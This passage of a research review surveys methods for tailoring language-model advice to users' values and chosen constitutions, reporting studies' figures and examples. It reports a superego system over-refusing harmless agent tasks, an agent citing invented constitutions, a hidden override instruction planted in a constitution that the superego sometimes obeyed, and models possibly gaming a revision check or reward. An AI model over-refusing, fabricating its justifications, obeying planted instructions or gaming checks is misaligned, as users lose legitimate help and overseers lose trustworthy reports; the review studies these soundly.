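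None of these correlations is close to 1. Poole and Jahanbakhsh also measured the overlap between the user's top value and the value the answer expressed most, counting ties. A score of 1 is a perfect match. On Llama, the average was 0.224 with no information, 0.337 with the full profile, 0.348 with the targeted prompt and 0.412 with adapters added. The full profile did almost as well as the targeted prompt on the top value, but the gap was larger for the top two values together (0.445 against 0.500).

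In one example, a user had been offered a six-month funded residency to produce a series on street vendors, but was also helping three older neighbours and a sister with newborn twins. The user's profile put achievement and self-direction near the top. The model recommended staying at home when given no profile or only the demographic prompt, but recommended the residency with every method that used the profile. The answer from the full profile also mentioned that staying would favour "face-to-face relationships", a low priority for this user. The model had apparently misread "face", the Schwartz value of protecting one's public image. A targeted prompt would have left that value out unless it was relevant.

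### What human readers noticed

All the scores so far come from a model. To check them, the researchers asked 51 people to each rate the values expressed in ten answers, on the same scale from 1 to 6. Half the answers came from the unsteered model and half from the model with the targeted prompt. The average rating of the values the prompt was meant to promote rose from 4.44 to 4.62 (0.19 before rounding). Ratings of the other values, relevant or not, hardly changed.

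The change was thus in the targeted values, but it was small. Even in unsteered answers, readers rated those values 1.2 points above the irrelevant ones, and steering widened that gap by about a sixth. A balanced answer to a dilemma tends to mention both sides, which probably explains why the gap was already large. Readers saw no overall drop in the other relevant values, although the prompt includes an instruction to subordinate some of them. This study did not include the stronger methods, which might have had a larger effect.

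The model's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.48, which is moderate agreement on a subjective task. This is stronger support for using the model to compare methods over thousands of answers than for trusting any single rating. The readers were also told to ignore how much they personally cared about each value, so the study does not establish whether people find value-matched advice more useful.

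### The cost in logical quality

A second model rated how well each answer's reasoning supported its recommendation, from 1 to 5. On Llama, the average fell from 4.00 without steering to 3.81 with the targeted prompt, 3.41 with adapters added and 3.16 with activation steering added. The full-profile prompt scored 3.64, so the targeted prompt did better on this measure as well as on fit.

Human judges saw a smaller decline. In a separate study, 52 people rated 299 answers using the same instructions:

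| Method | Human rating | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 4.10 | 3.97 |
| Targeted prompt | 4.04 | 3.88 |
| Targeted prompt and adapters | 3.88 | 3.41 |

Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the model judge partly penalises the values themselves. Even with the targeted prompt alone, it gave lower scores to answers steered towards personal values such as achievement (3.68) than to those steered towards social values such as caring (3.86). Their suspicion is plausible, but the human ratings are a weak check because the raters agreed so little. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement was only 0.10 between two human raters and 0.21 between the model and humans.

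The human study also left out activation steering, which had the worst scores, with 3.16 on Llama and 2.74 on Qwen when combined with the targeted prompt. Some of that decline looks real. In the residency example, this combination produced an answer that is muddled whether or not the reader shares the judge's values. It recommended the residency but also warned that "staying with the residency" might mean missing the chance to create something impactful.

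### Users who value power and success

The fit was not equally good for everyone. The table gives Llama's rank correlations for users with different top values.

| User's top value | Unsteered | Full profile | Targeted prompt | Targeted prompt and adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power over people | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Achievement | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Personal security | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
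| Caring | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Protection of nature | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.61 |

Poole and Jahanbakhsh conclude that self-enhancement values, such as power and achievement, are the hardest to steer a model towards. They conjecture that these values conflict with the model's cautious and prosocial defaults. The best method fits someone who cares most about power about as well as a profile pasted into the prompt fits someone who cares most about nature. The gap between social and personal values also appeared with Qwen and Gemini.

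The model seems to respond about as much to the "hardest to steer" users, those with self-enhancement values, as to those with self-transcendence values, but the first group starts with much lower correlations and stays behind. The targeted prompt raised the correlation by an average of 0.24 across the four self-enhancement values and 0.23 across the five self-transcendence values. With adapters added, the gain was larger for self-enhancement (0.42 against 0.36). Each row of the table rests on only eight people, so small differences between individual values mean little, but the group averages support the explanation that default values cause the gap.

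Joel's top two values, achievement and personal security, are among those with the poorest fit and are also hard to measure.

All of these results come from synthetic dilemmas, each written to set two values against each other and give both a fair case. Real questions often favor one side, leave out important facts or emerge over several messages. Poole and Jahanbakhsh have not shown that the gains carry over to real questions.

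### Letting the model score answers instead of choosing one

In the targeted prompt, a formula selects the values and the model makes the recommendation. In *Steerable Pluralism*, by Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), the model instead scores several candidate answers, and a formula picks one. They call their method few-shot comparative regression. The prompt includes some worked examples ("few-shot"), and the model sees all the candidates together ("comparative") and predicts numbers ("regression").

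The system handles one attribute at a time. For care, the prompt contains a definition, five similar questions with scored answers, and the new question with its candidates. The model writes a sentence of reasoning and a score from 0 to 100 for each candidate, which the system rescales to between 0 and 1. After doing this for every attribute a, the system measures how far each candidate y is from the user's target t:

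distance(y) = √ Σ_a (score_a(y) − t_a)²

The system then returns the candidate whose scores are nearest to the user's targets. In one example, the question is whether to end a relationship amicably or burn all bridges. The amicable answer scores 0.83 for care and the other scores 0. If the user's target for care is 1, the distances are 0.17 and 1, so the system returns the amicable answer. If the target is 0, it returns the other answer.

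The scale for care runs from harm at 0, through neutrality at 0.5, to compassion at the top, so a target of 0 means harm rather than indifference. A designer could not simply convert low priorities into low targets, because someone who ranks caring low on a Schwartz questionnaire presumably doesn't want harmful advice. Leaving care out of the target would be closer to what such a user means.

Adams and colleagues tested the method on two existing datasets. The Moral Integrity Corpus contains chatbot answers to moral questions from Reddit, with human annotations for six morals: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Adams and colleagues turned these annotations into numerical labels. An answer's label for care is 0.83 if two of its three annotators linked it to care and found that it agreed with a caring rule of thumb, and 0.5 if none linked it to care. The second dataset,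 HelpSteer2, has ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, which are qualities of writing more than values. The test sets had 336 questions from the first dataset and 500 from the second. A choice counted as correct if the chosen answer's human labels were the closest to the target.

The table compares the method with describing the target in the prompt and asking the model to choose. The results are averages over 60 targets for the first dataset and 50 for the second. HelpSteer2 has two answers per question, so random choices would be right about half the time.

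| Dataset | Model | Target in the prompt | Comparative regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Integrity Corpus | Llama, 3 billion parameters | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Moral Integrity Corpus | Llama, 70 billion parameters | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama, 3 billion parameters | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama, 70 billion parameters | 57.2% | 68.4% |

The method won every comparison, but its best result, 68.4%, was for qualities like verbosity. On moral values, it never reached 60%, and using a model more than twenty times larger barely helped. Noise in the human labels may partly explain this, since annotators could apply different rules of thumb to the same answer.

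Describing the target in the prompt worked less well as the number of attributes grew, and with all five HelpSteer2 attributes it did no better than chance. This fits the evidence against putting whole profiles in the prompt. Prompted models also struggled when the target was low on every attribute, whereas comparative regression did about equally well with high and low targets. Apparently, a model's defaults affect the result less when the model doesn't make the final choice. This might help users who care most about power or success, although nobody has yet tried it with their Schwartz profiles.

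The method is slow because the model needs a separate long prompt for every attribute. With the smaller Llama model, it took 131 seconds per moral question on one graphics processor, compared with 8 seconds for the ordinary prompt. However, the scores do not depend on the user, so a service can store them and match the same answers to a new user almost immediately. The service still needs a source of candidate answers. If every draft tells Joel to move home and look after his parent, the system can only return the draft that scores nearest to his target.

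## How does a model apply principles that a user has selected?

A review step can improve a draft answer by applying constitutional AI's loop of criticism and revision to it, which a system that only chooses among drafts can't do. The system supplies the constitution with each question instead of training the model on it, so the principles remain ordinary text outside the model.

Because the model receives the principles as text, users can read exactly what it was given. They can reword a principle and see the effect on the next answer, or keep one constitution for work and another for family matters. Someone auditing a bad answer can compare it with the text in use at the time, then delete one principle and ask the question again. Changing principles that were trained into the weights would require more training, and nobody could point to where a given principle is stored in the network.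 But these advantages only matter if the answers follow the text.

### Drafting, checking and revising

*Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a review loop that needs no training. One model performs every step, with a different prompt for each one.

First, the model receives the whole constitution and the user's question, and drafts an answer that should conform to all the principles. Next, it scores the draft on each principle from 1 (strongly disagree that it conforms) to 5 (strongly agree). If sᵢ is the score for principle i, the rule is:

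revise if the lowest sᵢ is below 3; otherwise return the draft

If the draft needs revision, the model writes a critique of it and then a new answer. The critique comes first so that the model can use it when writing the new answer, since a critique written afterwards could only justify changes already made.

In one example, a user asks where to buy a gun to protect their family. The draft lists licensed dealers and recommends checking local law. It scores 4 for respecting the limits of an AI's role, 4 for brevity, 3 for asking clarifying questions and 2 for considering different cultural perspectives. Only the last score is below the threshold. The critique is that communities disagree about gun ownership, and the revision adds a short paragraph about this. The revision still doesn't ask where the user lives, although the draft opened by saying that the answer depends on it.

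The researchers tested the loop on GPT-4.1-Mini, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Mistral-7B, a small open model. They used 500 prompts from each of two collections that include many attempts to draw out harmful answers, and wrote a constitution for each collection. They chose principles that developers would not have trained into the models, such as using gentle humour, including postcolonial critiques and mentioning major events in US history. The baseline was the first draft, which the model wrote with the full constitution in its prompt. A larger model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a violation.

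| Constitution | Model | Violations in the draft | Violations after Reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 principles | GPT-4.1-Mini | 7.7% | 3.5% |
| 12 principles | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 47.3% | 13.3% |
| 12 principles | Mistral-7B | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| 10 principles | GPT-4.1-Mini | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| 10 principles | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 16.9% | 6.0% |
| 10 principles | Mistral-7B | 13.8% | 7.7% |

Violations fell in every case, usually by more than half. But these percentages are averages over principles, so they make the answers look more compliant than they are. At a violation rate of 3.5% per principle, an answer that must follow 12 principles has about 0.4 violations on average (12 × 0.035). Claude Haiku's answers average about 1.6 violations, even after revision.

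The scoring model agreed with human raters in 81% of cases for one constitution and 89% for the other when judging whether an answer violated a principle. Human raters agreed with each other about as often. Bell and colleagues suspect that the scoring model gives higher scores to answers that explicitly mention each principle, which would inflate the scores of a method that revises answers one principle at a time.

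Some of the revised answers apply the constitution's principles where they don't fit. When a parent asked for help motivating a child to do chores, the draft scored 1 on the principle about US history, so the revision brought in the Great Depression and the Underground Railroad. Another user asked how to cause psychological harm by trolling people online. The draft refused but scored 1 for humour, so the model added a joke comparing a troll to a dinner guest who juggles knives. That principle called for humour only "where culturally appropriate", a condition the model apparently ignored. Because a single low score triggers a revision, the loop pushes the model to fit every principle into every answer. Users who write their own principles would benefit from specifying when each one applies.

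### What the extra steps cost

Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers usually charge by the token. With the 12-principle constitution, Reflect used an average of 3,717 tokens per question, five times the 742 for the draft alone. With a simpler constitution of honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, it used 591, or 3.7 times the draft's 159. The second ratio is lower because the model had already been trained to follow those three principles, and fewer drafts needed revision.

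The researchers also adapted an older method, Self-Refine, to work with a constitution. They describe its violation rates as comparable to Reflect's, but on the 12 principles, one round of Self-Refine left 1.8% violations and the full version left 1.4%, against 3.5% for Reflect. One round used 10 times as many tokens as the draft, and the full version used 28 times as many. Reflect uses far fewer tokens, but a user who cared a lot about compliance could get more of it with more checking.

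A service can avoid running the full loop for every answer by training the model on revised answers. Without any principles in its prompt, GPT-4.1-Mini scored an average of 1.68 out of 5 on the 12-principle constitution. After training on 1,664 revised answers, it scored 4.60, close to the 4.65 it achieved with the full loop. However, training puts the principles back in the weights, where the user can no longer edit them. The trained models also sometimes did worse than an ordinary model when the researchers ran them through Reflect. They may have learned to mention the principles without following them, which would let their drafts pass the check.

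*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from November, trains a model to check its answers against the principles it is given, rather than training it to follow a particular set. The model drafts, critiques and revises its answer in a single pass. It first learns this format from examples that mostly came from GPT-4.1. Reinforcement learning then rewards it when a judge model prefers the revision to the draft. The model could exploit this reward by writing bad drafts that are easy to improve, so a second comparison penalises drafts that are worse than the untrained model's answers. Each training question comes with a different random selection from a pool of 125 principles, which discourages the model from memorising any one set.

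The researchers trained five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and tested them on principles absent from the training pool. A judge model from a different company preferred the trained models' answers to those of the same models with a system prompt in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons, and to those of the original prompted loop in 66.8% to 86.9%. In a smaller check on one of the models, a majority of human raters preferred the new method to the prompted loop in 75% of 76 comparisons. The advantage was smaller on financial questions, where the trained Mistral-7B was preferred to the version with a system prompt in only 51.5% of comparisons, with a margin of error of five points.

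The single pass uses about 40% fewer tokens than the prompted loop, although more of them are output tokens, which cost more. Its final answers are also twice as long on average. That could have biased the judge, but the win rates held up when the researchers compared only answers no longer than the prompted loop's.

Both Reflect studies measure fidelity to a supplied constitution, which is the right thing to measure, but nobody in either study received answers based on principles they had chosen. The follow-up uses principles that came from people, but many are uncontroversial, such as being friendly, and the work is aimed more at hospitals, schools and other organisations than at individual users.

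The written critique helps with auditing, although both papers warn that it may misrepresent how the model reached its answer. An auditor can still compare the draft with the revision to see what changed, without relying on the critique.

### A library of constitutions and a dial for each

Most people will not write ten principles from scratch. *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson, Amer and colleagues, 2025) lets them pick from a library of ready-made constitutions, including ones for a vegan lifestyle, Jewish dietary law and material suitable for schoolchildren. In a prototype marketplace, users can also publish their own constitutions or copy and adapt someone else's.

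The system is designed for agents, which are models that plan and carry out tasks using tools such as email or a web browser. A second component, named the superego after Freud's term for the conscience, checks the agent's plans before the agent carries them out. The user sets an adherence level from 1 to 5 for each constitution. Level 1 is a gentle suggestion, levels 3 and 4 are strong recommendations, and level 5 is an absolute mandate. A "universal ethical floor", which is a set of rules against serious harm, applies whatever the user selects.

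Suppose a user selects the vegan constitution and asks an agent to arrange a dinner. If the agent plans to order a cheese board, the system intercepts the order and gives it to the superego, which can allow it, block it, propose an alternative or ask the user. At level 5 it should block the order and perhaps suggest a plant-based version. At level 1 it might allow the order, particularly if the guests had asked for cheese. Checking before the order is placed matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because a user can ignore bad advice but may not be able to undo a purchase.

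The superego runs alongside an existing model, so that model doesn't need retraining. The team connected the superego to Claude through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking models to outside tools and data. The agent's later behaviour therefore depends on whether the superego interprets the constitutions correctly and has access to enough of the agent's plan.

An agent fails to apply a user's constitutions properly when too many are active. When Watson and colleagues activated 28 for a picnic, the agent referred to only a few. It also justified its choices by citing a "Rawlsian" and a "Trauma-Aware" constitution, neither of which existed. This was one informal trial, but it agrees with the evidence that irrelevant statements in a value profile make models less accurate. An invented citation is worse than an omission for anyone auditing the agent, because the explanation appears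 to rest on the user's own rules. Watson and colleagues suggest limiting how many constitutions can be active at once.

Another informal trial shows why users should read a constitution before adopting it. Watson and colleagues hid an instruction in a constitution to override requests on a certain topic and have the agent write a poem about trees. The superego complied at first, then began refusing after repeated attempts. When the team edited the ethical floor to permit such overrides, it complied again. They interpret the refusals as a kind of intuitive suspicion. A more cautious reading is that the superego will sometimes obey a hidden instruction, and that whoever runs the system can also change the floor.

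### What the superego tests measured

The formal tests used HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents with harmless ones for comparison. On HarmBench, the superego reduced the share of harmful responses from 9.1% to 2.1% when the agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from an already low 0.7% to 0.025% when it was GPT-4o.

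On AgentHarm, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 72% of the harmful tasks by itself and 100% with the superego. But early versions of the superego also refused 52% of the harmless tasks, compared with about 2% for Claude alone. The team then reworded the ethical floor to explain, for example, that users are normally entitled to use their own email accounts. After these revisions, the superego refused 2.3% of harmless tasks and 96.6% of harmful ones. With Gemini, it refused about 75% of harmless tasks at first and about 50% after some tuning, the lowest figure the paper gives.

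Watson and colleagues argue that many of the "harmless" tasks Claude refused were suspicious. They reviewed 19 of the refusals and considered 11 appropriate, 3 debatable and 5 mistaken. They made these judgments themselves. They also revised the floor after seeing results on a benchmark, then reported the improvement on that same benchmark. The new wording does not target particular test questions, but a new set of tasks would test it more fairly.

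The larger problem is that the tests used the ethical floor as the main constitution. They therefore measure how well the system refuses generic harms, which it would do for any user anyway, and a system could score perfectly on both benchmarks while ignoring every constitution in its library. The tests don't show whether an agent with the vegan constitution plans vegan dinners, or whether level 4 differs from level 2.

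The paper proposes suitable experiments. In one, a shopping agent would buy groceries for a user with a severe nut allergy, and the researchers would count how often the superego blocked unsafe purchases. Another would test what happens when a user's constitution conflicts with the ethical floor. The paper reports no results for either.

The authors also built Creed Space, the service they demonstrate. Singularity University's *A New Moral Compass for AI*, an enthusiastic announcement about one of its own fellows, names Nell Watson as the team's leader and directs readers to the Creed Space site for the research. The paper suggests that people might one day sell constitutions through the marketplace, yet the authors declare no conflict of interest. Developers often test their own systems, and this doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it is a reason to want an outside test, especially of the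 personal constitutions.

### When two selected principles conflict

A user who selects several principles will eventually ask a question on which those principles conflict. The online essay *Constitutional AI Alignment* points out that a model that can notice a contradiction in its constitution is in effect free to choose how to resolve it, unless the constitution states which principle takes precedence.

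Ruth, an invented user, takes home $3,000 a month. She spends $2,400 on living costs and gives $300 to her church, which leaves $300 to pay off a $6,000 credit-card debt at 2% monthly interest. She asks for a plan to clear the debt within a year. Paying $300 a month would take 26 months, or 12 if she added the money she gives to the church.

Ruth has selected two principles. The first, on candour, is "Tell me plainly what would best get me to my goal." The second, on respect for religious practice, is "Treat my religious practice as settled and do not advise me to give it up." The table lists three possible answers, with invented ratings of how badly each one breaches each principle, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (seriously).

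| Answer | Breach of candour | Breach of respect |
|---|---|---|
| Advise pausing the donations for a year | 0 | 3 |
| Give both timetables and recommend neither | 1 | 1 |
| Plan for 26 months without mentioning the donations | 3 | 0 |

**Ordering** the principles makes the first one decisive and uses the second only to break ties. If candour comes first, the model advises Ruth to pause her donations. If respect comes first, it gives her the 26-month plan, and she may never notice the faster option. An ordering is easy to read and audit, but in this case it can't produce the middle answer, which many people in Ruth's position would probably want.

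**Weighting** allows a compromise. Watson and colleagues consider ranking constitutions by adherence level or position in a list, but object that this ignores how serious a violation is. They propose choosing the action with the lowest total cost:

cost of an answer = Σ (weight of principle × severity of breach)

They describe this as still under theoretical development. Suppose the adherence level serves as the weight, and Ruth sets candour to 3 and respect to 4. The penalties are then 4 × 3 = 12 for pausing the donations, 3 + 4 = 7 for giving both timetables, and 3 × 3 = 9 for the silent plan. The system picks the option with the lowest penalty, so it gives her both timetables. If she lowers candour to 1, the penalties become 12, 5 and 3, and it returns the silent plan.

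The result also depends on severity ratings that the user never sees. If the model rated the mention of a donation-free timetable as a breach of 2 instead of 1, that answer's total would be 11 at Ruth's original settings, and the model would choose the silent plan. Level 5 is also a problem. With respect at 5 and candour at 3, giving both timetables still has the lower total under the original ratings (8, against 9 for the silent plan), although it slightly breaches something Ruth called an absolute mandate. A designer would have to take level 5 out of the sum and treat it as a hard limit, which brings back ordering for the strictest principles.

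**Asking the user** avoids guessing, and Watson and colleagues recommend it for serious dilemmas. The system would ask Ruth whether her donations are open for discussion before it writes the plan. Her answer would settle the matter and could go into her constitution as an exception. However, asking raises the subject she wanted left alone, and an agent working unattended would have to stop and wait. Frequent questions would also undo the convenience of a constitution, so it makes sense to ask only when the best two answers are nearly tied or a mistake would be hard to reverse.

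Reflect, as tested, does none of these things. If it drafted the silent plan for Ruth, a low score for candour would trigger a revision, and the model would try to satisfy both principles, perhaps by giving both timetables. The researchers ran only one cycle, so nothing would check whether the revision had breached the other principle. Reflect's separate scores would let a designer set a stricter threshold for a more important principle. The trained version replaces the scores with a single decision to keep or revise the draft, and Bell and colleagues acknowledge that it has no explicit way to assign priorities.

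For now, a user who cares how a conflict between principles is resolved should write the resolution into them. Ruth could add: "You may tell me what a religious practice costs, but do not recommend that I stop." The middle answer would then not violate her principles about respect.

### A constitution with one strength setting

In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) distil a constitution into a small add-on, which they trained on synthetic advice conversations and stories based on Claude's constitution. An operator can adjust the add-on's strength while the model runs by multiplying its effect by a number, α. Adherence levels, by contrast, are instructions that a model has to interpret.

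A higher α helped the models resist attempts to extract harmful content, but also made them refuse more harmless requests. At the default α = 1, refusals of harmless requests rose by 10 to 18 percentage points on Qwen3.5-4B, the small model used for the main results. The trade-off was smooth enough for an operator to choose a balance between the two effects.

This setting is less flexible than a dial for each constitution. It strengthens or weakens the whole text at once, so Ruth could not use it to strengthen candour alone. Changing the wording would require training a new add-on.

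## Can a personal constitution be derived from a user's past choices?

Writing principles takes effort, but many people have already left evidence of what they want from a chatbot. On Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing language models, visitors read two answers to their own question and pick the better one. A system could try to infer a constitution from these picks. This resembles inferring a text profile from someone's ratings, but a constitution has to specify which answer a model should prefer instead of describing the person.

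### Working backwards from choices to principles

Constitutional AI starts with principles and uses them to choose between answers. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start with the choices and look for principles that would lead a model to make the same ones. Their goal is to find the constitution c that maximises

agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), with at most n principles in c

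where p_o stands for the original choices and p_M(c) for the choices that model M makes when it has c in its prompt. Agreement is the percentage of choices that are the same in both.

The search has five steps:

1. A language model sees one pair of answers at a time, along with the person's pick, and proposes short rules that might explain it, such as "select the more polite output". One of its two standard prompts asks for rules that favour bad traits, because a single prompt tended to produce too narrow a range.
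2. The system groups rules with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one rule from each group, picked at random.
4. A model applies each remaining rule to every pair and votes for the first answer, the second answer or "not relevant".
5. The system discards rules that are relevant to less than 10% of the pairs, ranks the rest by the number of correct votes minus the number of incorrect votes, and keeps the top n.

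The ranking favors broad rules, even over more accurate ones. A rule that applies to ten of 20 choices and gets eight right and two wrong scores 6, while a rule that applies to five and gets them all right scores 5.

Two tests indicate that the method can recover preferences a model doesn't already share. In the first, the researchers made 30 pairs of answers using three arbitrary rules, such as preferring cats to dogs. GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed with 38% of the choices without a constitution and 87% with a derived one. In the second, they reversed human choices from the AlpacaEval dataset and derived a constitution from 65 of them. This constitution raised GPT-4o's agreement with 65 other reversed choices from 27% to 66%. Rules picked at random, rather than tested and ranked, raised it only to 41%. On the original choices, the constitution lowered GPT-4o's agreement from 73% to 68%. GPT-4o already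 shared most of those preferences, and five short principles are cruder than its own judgment.

### Two users and 21 choices

The test on individuals was much smaller. Findeis and colleagues picked two anonymous Chatbot Arena users because their preferences differed. User A had made 12 judgments and user B nine. They used GPT-4o to derive a constitution of three principles for each user with each of six random seeds, then measured how many of the user's choices GPT-4o could reproduce. The table gives averages over the six runs.

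| What GPT-4o received | User A's choices reproduced | User B's choices reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| No constitution | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| The user's own constitution | 93.1% | 94.4% |
| The other user's constitution | 83.3% | 79.6% |

Each constitution helped only with its own user's choices, and the gains amounted to two choices at most. Without a constitution, GPT-4o already matched 10 of user A's 12 choices and 8 of user B's 9. User A's constitution raised the count to 11 in five runs and 12 in the sixth. User B's raised it to 9 in three runs and made no difference in the other three.

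This shows that a derived constitution can capture a difference between two people, but not how often it would, because the researchers tested each constitution on the same choices they had derived it from. They had too few choices to set any aside. They acknowledge the risk of overfitting, but they wanted to explain existing choices more than to predict new ones. Running six seeds doesn't make up for the small sample, since every run reused the same 21 choices. Picking two users who differed also made the constitutions look more personal than they might have for two users picked at random.

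The principles themselves are a further reason for doubt. User A's highest-scoring constitution favours answers that avoid anachronisms, avoid unrelated commentary on how people perceive exercise, and give context about the word "plagiarism". These rules apparently come from particular questions, partly because the researchers' prompt for this experiment asked for specific rules and discouraged generic ones. They would be useless for most new questions, and it is hard to see how they could explain all 12 choices. If each rule applied to one choice and GPT-4o picked at random on the other nine, as its instructions required, it would match about 7.5 choices on average. Unless user A kept asking the same few questions, GPT-4o was probably also relying on its own judgment.

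User B's principles, such as avoiding abrupt endings, are broader, but they concern good writing more than values.

Larger tests on new choices give more modest results. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) used six models to derive constitutions from three collections of human choices. A model applying the principles correctly predicted 64.5% of the choices they had set aside, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple majority vote among the principles was 69.5% accurate on the choices used to select the principles and 60.7% accurate on new ones. The drop could easily be larger for a constitution fitted to a dozen choices. But these collections pool many people's choices, and one consistent person might be easier to predict.

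### Several principles can fit the same choices

Collecting more choices would reduce overfitting but might not identify the right principle. Omar, an invented user, compares two answers to each of three questions.

| Omar's question | The answer he picks | The answer he rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Is my short story ready to send out? | "No, the ending doesn't work." | Three paragraphs of praise and a gentle hint about the ending |
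| Can I train for a marathon in six weeks? | "Not safely." | A long and cheerful training plan |
| Was my email to my boss rude? | "Yes, the second line was." | A long reflection on how people read tone differently |

The rules "select the shorter answer" and "select the more candid answer" both get three choices right and none wrong, so they tie in the ranking. Omar reads the answers on his phone and only wants them short. If the system keeps the rule about candour, the model may give him long, blunt criticism that he never wanted. Another 300 choices like these wouldn't help, because the shorter answer would also be the more candid one every time.

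A single choice between brevity and candour would help a lot. Suppose Omar asks whether his business plan is sound, and he can choose between "Looks great, good luck!" and four paragraphs explaining why he will run out of money by spring. He should pick the first if he wants brevity and the second if he wants candour.

Findeis and colleagues acknowledge this problem and connect it to what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, in which very different models fit the same data equally well. A principle can therefore predict someone's choices without being the reason for them. Some of the constitutions derived from AlpacaEval include a rule to prefer answers with redundant information, and the researchers doubt that anyone consciously followed it. User A's results have the same problem on a smaller scale. Two of the constitutions derived from those 12 choices each reproduced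 11 of them, but one has a rule about getting the history of the Beatles right and the other has one about mentioning specific scenes or characters.

### Asking for reasons as well as choices

A more direct remedy is to ask people why they chose an answer. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a user types "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both answers politely ask for clarification. The annotator preferred the longer one and wrote that the shorter one seemed a little snarky, partly because it asked the user to rephrase the question in English. From the choice alone, an observer might have concluded that the annotator likes detail.

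The Grounded Constitutional AI method has a model turn such explanations into general principles. It then groups similar principles, summarises the most central ones in each group, and keeps the summaries that best predict people's choices. These summaries make up half of the constitution, and the other half comes from people's general statements about how AI should behave.

General statements matter because choices between answers rarely touch on some of the things people care about. If both answers are safe, choosing between them doesn't show how much a person values safety. In the study's data, words related to safety appeared in 2.5% of the reasons for choices and 10.7% of the general statements. For fairness, the figures were 0.7% and 11.5%.

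The researchers tested the method with 101 people. Fifty-one compared a grounded constitution with one derived by Inverse Constitutional AI, each with ten principles, and 41 of them personally preferred the grounded one. The other 50 rated principles individually, without seeing the whole list. They rated the two sets almost the same, and the only significant difference, in fairness, favoured Inverse Constitutional AI. Bell and colleagues conclude that how principles combine matters more than people had appreciated. The lists suggest a simpler explanation, because the one from Inverse Constitutional AI is mostly variations on giving clear and detailed answers. Nobody would object to any of these principles, but together they leave out honesty, harm and bias.

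The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of asking for reasons, because only the grounded method had access to the general statements. Those statements probably explain much of the preference. All 70 survey responses that mentioned valuing safety, ethics or fairness favoured the grounded constitution. The study also combined many people's views into one constitution, so the method's value for individuals remains untested. A service could adapt the method by letting users briefly explain a choice and asking them separately about commitments their choices would rarely reveal.

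### Learning from mistakes, and from what models follow

Inverse Constitutional AI derives a constitution once, but people keep making choices. *MAC* (Thareja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that revises its rules whenever they lead to errors. One model applies the current rules to a batch of eight documents, and the system lists that model's mistakes. Another model decides whether to add, edit or remove a rule, and specialised models draft any new wording. The system accepts a change only if it improves the score on that batch. At the end, it returns the version of the rules that did best on separate validation documents.

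The main task was finding private information in legal, financial and medical documents, with 160 documents for learning and 16 for the final test in each field. On an F1 scale from 0 to 100, the largest model scored 67.3, 45.5 and 26.7 in the three fields. The better of two existing methods for automatically improving prompts scored 50.1, 28.8 and 20.6. The final constitutions had nine rules on average, many of which include exceptions. For example, one legal rule covers specific dates of births and deaths but excludes phrases such as "on a day in June".

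None of these tests involved personal values. A personal version could treat every wrongly predicted choice as an error. If Omar picked the short, flattering answer about his business plan, the system might remove the rule about candour. But unlike the correct labels for a document, a person's choices can vary with tiredness, mood or simple inconsistency. Thareja and colleagues warn that with a noisy measure of success, the system may learn rules that improve the score without improving the result. They also note that new rules can conflict with old ones.

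A rule that predicts choices may still be hard for a model to follow when it writes an answer. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined both how well principles predict people's choices and how well models follow them. It collected 185 principles from AI constitutions, members of the public and psychology, including Schwartz's theory. A small Llama model used each principle to choose between two answers in 1,800 conversations. Its choices matched people's 57.8% of the time on average, and only 62.5% of the time with the best principle. Positive wording ("choose the response that is most reliable") multiplied the odds of a match by 1.27 compared with negative wording ("least unreliable"), which would raise a 55% match to about 61%.

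The researchers then trained a model on 58 of Anthropic's principles and had it answer 300 new questions. For each principle, a judge model compared these answers with the model's answers from before the training. On average, the judge preferred the trained model's answers 45.5% of the time, so the training seems to have made the model slightly worse at following its own constitution. The rate ranged from 62.7% for avoiding aggression to 23.3% for a principle on ethical sensitivity. Eight of the ten principles the model followed best had negative wording, and eight of the ten it followed worst had positive wording.

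Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that models follow clear prohibitions more easily than abstract ideals. Their training conversations may also have contributed, since all of them were about avoiding harm and would mostly teach caution. Either way, the wording that best predicts people's choices may not be the best for instructing a model. Shortening the list seems to make little difference, as a model trained on 15 of the 58 principles had an average win rate of 45.9% and similar results on safety tests.

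Putting a derived constitution in the prompt avoids training but doesn't guarantee better answers. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) reports improvements to the method for deriving constitutions, but adding the resulting constitutions to a model's prompt did not clearly improve its answers. The evaluation was limited, and it measured general quality rather than how well the answers fit one person.

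### What a user needs to check and correct the result

A user who receives a derived constitution should be able to see which past choices support each principle, which contradict it, and what other principles would fit the choices equally well. Omar could then see "shorter" and "more candid" side by side, supported by the same three choices, and pick the right one. If he wasn't sure, the system could show him the question about the business plan. Bell and colleagues regard derived constitutions as candidates that people still have to discuss and ratify, and a personal constitution likewise needs the user's approval.

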